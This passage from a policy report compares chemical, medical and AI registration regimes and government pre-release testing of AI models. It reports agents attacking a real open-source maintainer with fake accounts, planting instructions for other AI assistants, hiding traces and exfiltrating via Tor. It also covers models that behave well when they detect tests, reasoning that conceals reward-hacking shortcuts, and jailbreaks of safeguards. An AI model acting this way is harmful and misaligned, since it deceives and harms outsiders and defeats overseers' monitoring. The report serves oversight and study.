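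A poor drug trial usually hurts the company that runs it, because it may miss a real benefit, whereas a poor test for a dangerous capability is more likely to give the developer the reassuring result it wants. An AI declaration would therefore have to cover elicitation as well, including the tools the model can use, the number of attempts it gets and any extra training. Someone would also have to judge whether the planned test was demanding enough, because a developer can declare an easy test and then follow its plan exactly.

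## Chemical registration in Europe

Researchers who must stick to the test they registered can still choose an easy one. European chemical law removes much of that choice. REACH, the EU regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals, lists the hazards that a company must investigate and the standard tests for each. It shows what happens when a regulator demands evidence of danger from thousands of companies at once.

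### No data, no market

Under the "no data, no market" rule, a company must register a chemical with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before making or importing one tonne or more of it a year. Companies that make or import the same chemical register together. One of them, the lead registrant, files the shared hazard data, and the others file shorter dossiers.

The requirements are cumulative, so a company in the highest band has to meet those in every row of this table. The table lists only the main tests.

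| Tonnes a year | Tests added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, poisoning from a single dose, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | Genetic damage in mammalian cells, 28 days of repeated doses, a screening test for harm to reproduction, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 days of repeated doses, harm to the fetus, long-term harm to aquatic life, build-up in the body |
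| 1,000 or more | An extended study of reproduction, harm to the fetus in a second species |

Tonnage is a proxy for how many people will come into contact with a chemical, not how toxic it is. A company that makes 900 kilograms a year of a powerful poison does not have to register it. A company registering an existing chemical in the lowest tonnage band has to submit only basic physical and chemical data if nothing suggests that the chemical is hazardous.

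Before a company starts one of the animal tests in the two highest bands, it must send ECHA a testing proposal, and the agency decides whether the test should go ahead. The company therefore commits to a method before it knows the result, as in a registered trial.

Companies had to register existing chemicals in stages, ending in May 2018. By then they had filed nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over*. These covered roughly 21,500 substances. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) counts 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances under the last deadline alone, or about three companies per substance. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 13,978 new and updated dossiers in 2025, and 362 substances registered for the first time.

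### Complete dossiers and adequate ones

ECHA checks that each incoming dossier is complete. Software does much of this work, and staff looked at 31% of dossiers themselves in 2025. The agency accepted about 99% of the dossiers it decided on that year, issuing 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones. Some of the 151 dossiers were rejected only because the company had not paid its fee.

The agency does not judge the quality of the studies until a later compliance check, which covers only some dossiers. Meanwhile, the company can sell the chemical.

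*REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015), a study by two German agencies, evaluated eight endpoints in 1,814 accepted dossiers for substances in the highest band. Endpoints are the properties a dossier has to cover, such as harm to reproduction or toxicity to aquatic life.

In a quick screening, 58% of the dossiers failed on at least one endpoint, usually on only one or two. Another 42% contained something that the screening could not resolve, typically data borrowed from another chemical or a reason for skipping a test. Only one dossier passed on all eight endpoints.

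In *REACH Compliance*, a second report in the series, Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) examined many of the unresolved cases in the same dossiers. In a later report, also titled *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) examined a random sample of 500 dossiers from the next lower tonnage band. The reported figures are shares of endpoint entries, not of whole dossiers.

| Result | 1,000 tonnes or more | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
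|---|---|---|
| Met the requirements | 19% to 56%, depending on the endpoint | 14% to 57%, average 45% |
| Did not meet them | 12% to 61% | 9% to 46%, average 24% |
| Unresolved | 12% to 61% | 11% to 76%, average 31% |

It is easy to misread the average of 24% as the share of bad dossiers, which must be much higher. Data on toxicity to aquatic life and other wildlife failed in 46% of dossiers, so at least 46% had a gap. If failures on the eight endpoints were independent, the share with at least one would be:

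1 − 0.76⁸ ≈ 0.89

Failures probably cluster in careless companies' dossiers, which would make the true share lower than 89%.

The unresolved entries may be the more serious problem. For harm to reproduction in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, the reviewers could not reach a conclusion on 76% of entries, even after three rounds of checks. A regulator can read all the toxicology in such a filing and still not know whether the company has answered the question.

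Some companies had tested a material that differed from the substance they registered. In the 2017 report, the test material matched the registered substance in 66% of the main studies and did not match in 28%. The reviewers could not tell in the other 6%. These figures exclude studies openly borrowed from another chemical. An AI developer would make the same mistake by testing an early version of a model and releasing a later one.

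A gap in a dossier does not mean the chemical is dangerous. The German reviewers also warned that their method was not comparable with ECHA's official compliance check. For borrowed data, they mostly checked the paperwork rather than the science. Still, their work is the best evidence on typical dossiers, because ECHA has tended to select dossiers it already suspects for its checks.

### Checking more dossiers

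ECHA's own early results were similar. By the end of 2013, it had checked more than 1,000 dossiers, mostly not chosen at random, and found 69% deficient, according to its director of evaluation in *Mind the Gap*, BfR's abstracts from a German workshop. In 2018, the agency asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations (74%), according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*.

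The law at the time required ECHA to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, so a company with a poor dossier could reasonably expect nobody to read it closely. After the German findings became public, ECHA planned to check about 30% of all registered substances by 2027, and the European Commission raised the legal minimum from 5% to 20%.

By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 23% of all registrations and 34% of those for 100 tonnes or more (Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*). From 2021 to 2025, it issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 pieces of missing information, an average of between five and six per decision (CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*).

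Checking registrations is slow. In 2025 ECHA concluded 190 compliance checks, ten fewer than planned. One check can cover many companies because they share data, but 190 is few for a register of more than 20,000 substances. (A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer filings to read.) After a final decision, the company needs time to run the tests, and ECHA then has to assess the new results. If the company does not respond, ECHA passes the case to national authorities.

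ECHA also depends heavily on the laboratories that companies hire. In 2025 it asked for 12 audits of studies, 11 of them chosen at random and one because of a specific concern.

Companies do not always keep their dossiers current either. In a statement reposted by Certifico (2026), ECHA lists a lack of timely updates among the system's main problems, along with the availability and quality of data.

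The dossiers still help officials find dangerous chemicals. In 2025 ECHA screened 119 substances that companies had newly registered above 100 tonnes or moved up to that level. It found that 18 of them, about 15%, might need an official hazard classification or a restriction. Officials could not have drawn up this short list of substances to investigate from names and addresses alone.

### Borrowing data from a similar chemical

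Companies often report a property of their chemical without testing the chemical itself. The most common way is read-across, which means predicting the property from a test on a similar chemical. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* reports that 24.4% of what companies submit is read-across and 31.9% is experimental studies. About half of those studies date from before REACH took effect.

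The law accepts three kinds of similarity for read-across: the chemicals share a functional group (a cluster of atoms that reacts in a typical way), they come from or break down into the same substances, or their effects change in a regular pattern across a family.

A company that used data on heptane to predict the effects of hexane could miss hexane's most important danger. Hexane is a solvent with six carbon atoms in a chain. Workers who breathe too much of it can lose feeling in their hands and feet, because the body turns it into a compound that damages nerves. Heptane has one more carbon atom and an almost identical structure, but it produces much less of that kind of compound and is far less harmful to nerves.

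Read-across resembles the substantial equivalence standard for clearing medical devices in the United States, but it applies to one property at a time, and someone must have tested the other chemical. It can therefore be informative, though less so than a direct test.

Suppose that one chemical in ten harms the fetus, and that an animal test catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. A clean result on the chemical itself lowers the estimated risk from 10% to about 2.4%. Now suppose that the company tests a similar chemical instead. If the chemical of interest is harmful, the similar one is harmful too 60% of the time, and if it is harmless, 4% of the time. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.55:

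(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.04 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.9) ≈ 0.55

The estimate falls only to just under 6%. If the chemicals are less alike than the company believes, it falls by even less.

ECHA rejects many read-across arguments. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* (Ball et al., 2016) found that 81 of 388 testing proposals involved read-across and that ECHA approved 50 of the 81 at least in part. A larger set of decisions on testing proposals, up to August 2023, contained 304 read-across arguments, of which ECHA accepted 49%. It accepted arguments based on a group of chemicals more often than those based on a single similar chemical. These figures probably overstate how often ECHA accepts read-across in general, because a company that files a testing proposal is offering to produce new data. ECHA can also approve the testing plan and still reject the prediction once the results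 are in.

George Cartlidge of ECHA wrote in slides published by EFSA (2025), the EU's food safety agency, that read-across often fails compliance checks. The reasons included poor documentation, weak source studies, uncertainty about which substances the company was comparing, and missing data on what the body does with each chemical, which is where hexane and heptane differ.

Companies have challenged such rejections. ECHA's *Board of Appeal's latest decision emphasises the importance of fully justifying read-across* describes a challenge that a company lost. A company has to show that two chemicals have similar structures and properties, and also explain why the similar structures cause the similar properties.

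### New chemicals in the United States

Unlike the European rules, the American law on new chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act, does not require a company to carry out a standard set of toxicity tests first. The company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it begins production. The notice gives the chemical's identity and structure, its uses, the planned volume and the expected exposure of workers. The company must also send any test data it already has.

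In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The rule gives companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because they have to hand over the results if they find a problem. The 2023 American reporting requirement for AI had the same weakness.

The EPA fills the gap by estimating toxicity from structure. Its chemists compare the new molecule with similar ones that have been tested, run computer models, and check whether it belongs to a chemical family that has caused concern before. This is essentially read-across, except that the regulator does it instead of the company and has no stake in a reassuring answer.

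In the early 1990s, American and European officials tested how well the EPA could predict a chemical's properties from its structure. They compared the EPA's predictions for more than 100 chemicals with test results that European companies had already filed. Accuracy varied widely from one property to another. Such predictions are least reliable for a molecule when no similar molecule has been tested.

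Until 2016, a company could generally start production if the EPA did not act within the review period. Since then the agency has had to decide on every new chemical. If it has too little information, it must issue an order restricting the chemical, and it can require tests. Missing data therefore puts the company at a disadvantage, which was mostly not the case under the earlier law.

The European system gives officials measured data for many chemicals, including old ones, while the American system gives them a quick, inexpensive estimate for each new chemical. Much of the European data is poor, and officials have to spend years finding out which parts. Even the bare American notice contains the structure of the molecule, and chemists know a good deal about how structure relates to toxicity. The size and design of an AI model are a much weaker guide to whether it can write a working cyberattack.

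Britain has tried a third arrangement since leaving the EU. It set up its own register but gave companies with existing EU registrations extra time to supply the data. As a result, most dossiers still contained little data at the end of 2025, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* from HSE, the British safety regulator. For those chemicals, the register is for now little more than a list of suppliers. HSE therefore concentrated its compliance checks on new substances. It completed 13 checks in 2025, and six led to draft decisions.

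### Expense and animal testing

Chemical companies object that the European system costs too much. The European Commission's 2018 review of REACH estimated that registration under the first two deadlines cost roughly €2.5 billion. A single extended study of a substance's effects on reproduction can cost several hundred thousand euros, which a large manufacturer can absorb more easily than a small importer. Companies that sell the same substance can reduce their costs by sharing data and splitting the bill.

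Their other main argument is about animal testing. The same study can use more than a thousand rats, and REACH allows animal testing only as a last resort, as Humane World for Animals (2026) emphasizes. Companies can fairly say that the law required them to look for alternatives and that regulators then faulted them for using read-across. This is a good defence of a well-argued prediction, but not of a missing explanation or of presenting a study of the wrong substance as a study of the right one.

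After the German reviews, the industry accepted that many dossiers needed improvement. In 2019 its European association, Cefic, began a program in which member companies re-examined their own dossiers.

AI developers could not cite animal welfare as a reason not to test, and they can rerun an evaluation on each new version of a model. But REACH relies on test methods that governments have standardized internationally since the early 1980s, so an official can at least tell whether a company followed the recognized procedure. AI has no comparable set of agreed tests for dangerous capabilities.

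## Government testing before release

Officials can avoid depending on a developer's choice of tests by testing the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this since November 2023. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither body keeps a register or issues licenses.

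### How a government test works

AISI tests the model itself, sometimes before release, whereas a registry official reads what the company has written about it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Opus 4.5 and a related model often refused to do the research, which left fewer chances to observe any.

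AISI tests hacking ability in simulated networks called cyber ranges. The testers give an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it work by itself over many steps. They also try to bring out its full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that developers let the institute switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI has also given agents access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it.

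Testers can give human specialists the same task as the model, so that officials learn how much the model would add to what an attacker can already do, which they can't learn from its score alone. For example, a specialist might need two days to get through a network that the model gets through in an hour.

The government test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps shows why long tasks matter. Nobody could have worked out that result from the hacking score Moonshot published. Suppose that a model has a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps and cannot retry a step. Its chance of completing the attack is:

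0.95³² ≈ 0.19

A developer that tested each step of an attack separately would report a score of 95%, although the model would complete only about one attack in five. The model would do much better if it could retry, so officials need to see the whole attempt.

An institute that tests several companies' models in the same way can also compare them. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests in cyber, chemistry and biology. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried, but protection varied by company. They once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules, but later needed longer. A developer's filing cannot show how its safeguards compare with a competitor's unless both have faced the same attackers.

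### Access in Britain and the United States

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None. Companies agree to share their models. | A June 2026 executive order inviting companies to share them |
| Time allowed | Whatever the company agrees to | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Kind of access | Can include unreleased versions, filters switched off and the model's full written reasoning | Previews of models above a classified threshold |
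| Power to stop a release | None | None under the order, but the government has used export controls |
| Institute's annual budget | Roughly $80 million | $10 million |

The closest cooperation began under voluntary agreements. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described working with both institutes to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' safeguards (Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*).

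US arrangements for government testing changed several times in 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the dispute concerned a suspected jailbreak. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign customers from the rest, so it cut off everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

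The American government can order a model withdrawn very quickly if it is worried enough. But a developer cannot tell in advance which test result would lead to such an order, because no published rule links test results to withdrawal.

In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). A month later, it had still not released the text, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

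CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the center has no permanent leader and that the administration recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Officials can act on unpublished findings, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone softened them.

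Britain's AISI depends on companies' goodwill for early access to models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this access has been under threat. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that the institute already received recent frontier models before deployment, and that legislation might come eventually (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). In October, the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith (2026) calls these powers very broad in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

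In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law. For example, there is no legal right to obtain models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, and no power to halt deployment. The committee also points out that a company has no obligation to act if AISI considers its model more dangerous than the company does.

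### The test of July 2026

In late July 2026, while comparing a new cyber range with an older one, AISI ran the same kind of challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people.

In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 looked for a way to solve the challenge through a real, unrelated open-source project on GitHub, where programmers share code. The agent researched the people who maintained the project and submitted a malicious change to the code. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also tried to hide instructions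 where other programmers' AI assistants might read and follow them.

The maintainer refused the change. AISI found out on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour and later found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. One agent posted public messages inviting other agents on the same challenge to work with it, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was deliberate and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Results under these conditions do not show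 how often customers would see such behavior. AISI also set up some challenges incorrectly, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Other agents misbehaved even though they had the information they needed.

None of the registration forms in China or the American states has a question that would have revealed this behavior. The EU's model report comes closest, because it covers loss of human control, but a developer can report only what its own tests have revealed. AISI discovered by accident, while measuring hacking skill, that a model would deceive a stranger to finish an exercise.

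Anthropic found similar behavior in separate incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. It identified two problems, recklessness and a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real, and acknowledged that its earlier system cards had described only milder forms of both. A regulator who had read those cards would have had some warning, but not of anything this serious.

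This was also not a success for testing before release, because customers had access to Mythos 5 in June, at least six weeks before AISI discovered the problem.

### What the model said and what it did

AISI then examined why the model had behaved this way. During the attack, Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack.

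An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work, then continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then started the model from the edited summary and either let it carry on, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

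After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behavior did not change. Even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the agent's notes, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That last result is a little less damning than it sounds, because a real operator would normally put such an order in the instructions.

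Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. An official who chats with a model through a test account, as Chinese officials do, would therefore have heard such a model call the attack harmful even though it would go on to attack.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Plenty of human programmers keep such a file, so it is very weak evidence. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the attack was acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks may be the cause, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data.

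The team built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether the incident was a one-off, and gave them to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In each challenge, the model was allowed to attack only its assigned target, and the researchers recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column shows how often the model wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

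| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

These percentages measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do. A regulator worried about loss of control needs to know both. A model that can break into a hospital's computer systems but never tries unless asked is dangerous mainly when a criminal uses it, while one that tries without being asked can also harm others when its user means no harm.

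### When a test understates what a model can do

A low score can mean that the testers did not give the model enough time, tools or attempts. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text before it finished, so it might have scored above 8% in longer tests. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason in its output was a practical obstacle. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also stopped mostly for such reasons, for example because they could not open an email account. GPT-5.5's 0% may therefore show only that the obstacles were effective.

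Rare behavior also takes many attempts to find. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in 1 of 35 runs. If that was its true rate and the runs were independent, a tester with time for only five runs would have had this chance of seeing it:

1 − (34/35)⁵ ≈ 0.13

For Mythos 5, with 9 runs out of 43, the chance would have been about 69%. These figures are rough because the real runs were not fully independent, as some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

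A test result is usually treated as a minimum measure of what a model can do. If a model gets through half of a network, officials know it can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that it failed with those tools and that number of attempts. Government testers can raise the minimum by switching off filters and trying more prompts, which most outsiders cannot do.

Realistic testing has become harder to do safely since July. AISI gave its agents open internet access to make a test realistic, which allowed them to reach real people. It has since tightened internet access and added live monitoring (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Those changes were necessary, but they could hide abilities that depend on the internet unless testers build convincing substitutes for the websites an attacker would use.

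### When a model recognizes a test

Convincing substitutes are hard to build. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might not have attacked a real outsider. But in July, Mythos 5's reasoning also described its target as simulated when the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting such attacks as important evidence of a problem even when the model has stated that its surroundings are simulated.

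The opposite error occurs when a model realizes that someone is testing its conduct and behaves well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterward, it correctly identified the purpose in 45% of cases. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their conduct much more often and attacked far less. Their good results may reflect better training, greater suspicion or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on the explanation. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the results to training, which seems the right conclusion from their data.

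This weakens a good result considerably. In the earlier biology example, a reassuring result on a test that catches 60% of dangerous models lowered the estimate of danger from 2% to just under 1%. Suppose that half of the dangerous models that would have failed now recognize the test and hide the problem. The test then catches only 30% of dangerous models. If it still wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio for a pass is:

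0.70 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.74

The estimate falls only to about 1.5%. An alarming result is also weaker evidence, with a ratio of 6 instead of 12, but it would still justify a second test.

Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, as AISI did, and give little weight to good behavior in runs where they find them. They can also make simulations more realistic, which AISI is working on. Neither method is certain to work, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. A company that files a clean result has the same problem, and an official who sees only the score cannot tell how often the model suspected a test.

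### Time, staff and permission

Thirty days is a short time to build a new test, run it many times and have specialists judge the answers. It is better suited to repeating existing tests. The EU's Code of Practice suggests about the same time, 20 business days, for most evaluations. But testers may not be ready when a fixed period begins. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could not resume most of its work until around October 1. A developer that wanted one of those tests in August would have had to wait or release its model without the test.

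The institutes can also examine only a few models. AISI used seven in July and eight in the follow-up, while China's regulator adds about two services to its register every day. This difference matters less than it seems to, because only a few companies train frontier models. A greater problem is that each important update may need new testing. Anthropic alone made five of the eight models in AISI's follow-up.

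A government can download and test an open-weight model without the company's permission, but only after the company has published the weights, when everyone else can download them too.

There is a serious argument against making testing compulsory for models that stay on a company's servers. Companies voluntarily gave AISI the access it needed for its investigation, including unfiltered models and their full reasoning. RUSI observes that companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company that expects a test to lead to a fine has good reason to provide only the minimum and have lawyers answer questions.

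Voluntary access is least dependable when a company has an alarming result and a competitor is about to launch. That is when officials most need to examine the model, but the company can decline. A legal right to obtain the model would guarantee officials a minimum level of access, and companies could still offer more. Britain could also keep AISI separate from whichever body imposes penalties, so that engineers remain willing to talk to its researchers.

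### Discoveries that testers do not expect

A model could also produce dangerous knowledge that neither a filing nor an official test would reveal. If a company's model found a new weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, a registry entry listing the company's name, the model's size and its intended uses would not change. Even a good evaluation might miss the discovery, because testers often set problems whose answers they already know.

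The government would probably learn about a dangerous capability only if the company understood what it had found and decided to report it. The details would be too dangerous to publish in a transparency report, so the company would need a confidential way to share them with the government.

That would be fairly easy for a large company that regularly deals with officials. A smaller developer might not recognize such a finding, might prefer to sell it, or might not know which agency to call.

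## What a filing must contain to reveal a dangerous capability

No existing registration regime gives officials all the information they would need to recognize a dangerous AI model, but most of the necessary disclosure requirements already appear in rules for AI, medical products or chemicals.

| Regime | Filings | Asks what the product can do? | Who tests it | New filing after an update? | Who checks the filing | What the public sees |
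|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI services in China | 1,245 by October 2026 | No, mostly what it says | Developer, then officials through a test account | Rarely | Provincial and national officials | Company, product, purpose, filing number |
| Frontier models in New York and California | A few large developers | Yes, in summary | Developer | If the developer considers the change substantial | Nobody, routinely | Framework and report, with redactions |
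| Frontier models in the EU | Confidential | Yes, for four risks | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Yes, if the case for release no longer holds | AI Office | At most a summary |
| Medical devices in the US (510(k)) | Thousands a year | Only compared with an earlier device | Manufacturer | If the change could significantly affect safety | FDA, before sale | A summary |
| Clinical trials in the US | More than 500,000 | Yes, planned outcomes and often results | Researchers | Yes, and old versions stay visible | Mostly outsiders | Nearly everything |
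| Chemicals in the EU | Nearly 90,000 by 2018 | Yes, in more detail at higher tonnages | Laboratories that companies hire | Yes, but often late | ECHA, for a minority | Most hazard data |
| British government testing | None | Officials find out for themselves | AISI | If the company offers the new version | Not applicable | Selected reports |

In general, regulators with many filings learn little about danger from each one. China has more than a thousand entries and does not ask about weapons or hacking, while the EU wants detailed test results from a few companies. European chemical law is a partial exception, because companies must submit hazard data on thousands of substances. However, ECHA has checked the quality of only a minority of registrations. The FDA reviews every 510(k) filing before the device goes on sale, but it mostly judges the device against an earlier one.

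Unless the government does the testing, whoever makes or studies the product also runs or pays for the tests. This is less of a problem when the law specifies the test, as it does for chemicals, or when researchers state in advance which outcomes they will measure. AI developers still choose most of their own tests.

### Ten fields

A form designed to reveal dangerous capabilities would need about ten fields.

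| Field | What the developer files | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version and parentage | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and the models this one came from | Testing one version and releasing another |
| Training | Computation at each stage, and what the training rewarded or penalized | Misreading results because of how the developer trained the model |
| Planned tests | Each test and its danger threshold, before testing starts | Choosing the test after seeing the scores |
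| Raw results | Every attempt, with the tools, time and prompts the testers used | Passing off a weak test as a weak model |
| Results without safeguards | Scores with filters off and refusals trained away | Mistaking a refusal for an inability |
| Comparisons | Scores beside those of the previous version and of one fixed older model | Small increases that add up unnoticed |
| Internal use | What the company does with the model before release | Hearing of a model only when it goes on sale |
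| Changes | A new filing within days of certain events | An entry for a model that has since changed |
| Responsible person | An officer who is liable for false statements | Vague or careless answers |
| Outside access | Who has tested the model, what access they had and what the company refused | Depending entirely on the company's account |

Large developers could already provide much of this information. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has sections on elicitation, independent outside testing, and whether the model recognized tests or deliberately did badly on them.

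### Identifying the model

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single number in that file. If the model the company tested and the model it sells have different fingerprints, an official can see that the models differ. Companies will often have good reasons for testing a late draft, and they can then file both fingerprints and explain what changed. Testing the wrong version is a plausible mistake, since more than a quarter of the main studies in one review of European chemical dossiers used a material that did not match the registered substance.

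A filing should name the model that the new one was fine-tuned from, so officials know where to look for dangerous capabilities. A model fine-tuned from one with strong hacking skills will probably have them too. But the new model still needs its own tests, because fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original, as Fortune reported.

The form should also list the tools and other models that the product works with. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has some. A test of each model alone might find nothing alarming, though the two together could be dangerous.

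Two companies that did the same work could report quite different totals for training computation, depending on what they count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should include the computation it used to generate artificial training data, to restart a run that crashed, or to try a technique that didn't help. Regulators could avoid much of this ambiguity by asking for each amount separately on the form.

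The filing should also state how much computation the model used for each answer during testing. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it ran for longer before answering. A company that gave its model one minute per problem could truthfully report a low score for a model that would do far better in an hour.

### Shortcuts and written reasoning

A training error at Google shows why officials need to know what a model's training rewarded, as well as how much computation it used. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers read this text for signs that a model is cheating or has identified the task as a possible test, so text without these signs can look reassuring.

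*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's longer report.

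| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, when it was cheating more. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty was why the model stopped mentioning them in the penalized run. That run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google sells, so these figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

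A clean record can be much weaker evidence after such training. Suppose that half of a model's high-scoring answers come from shortcuts, and that honest answers never mention one. If an official reads the reasoning behind one high-scoring answer and finds no mention of a shortcut, the chance that the model took one falls from 50% to about 10% using the rates from the start of the run, but only to 27% using the rates from the end.

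Regulators could use one line of the form to ask whether any stage of training rewarded or penalized the written reasoning. They should also ask how the company checked, because Google's penalty was an accident, and a company that had not noticed a similar one would sincerely answer no.

### Testing the model

The developer should declare its tests and thresholds before testing starts, for the same reason that medical researchers name a primary outcome before a trial. It could add tests later, as long as it marked them as additions and still reported the original ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would also require developers to explain why their testing methods are sufficient and at what point they would notify the government. An official could then dispute specific claims in those explanations before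 the results arrive.

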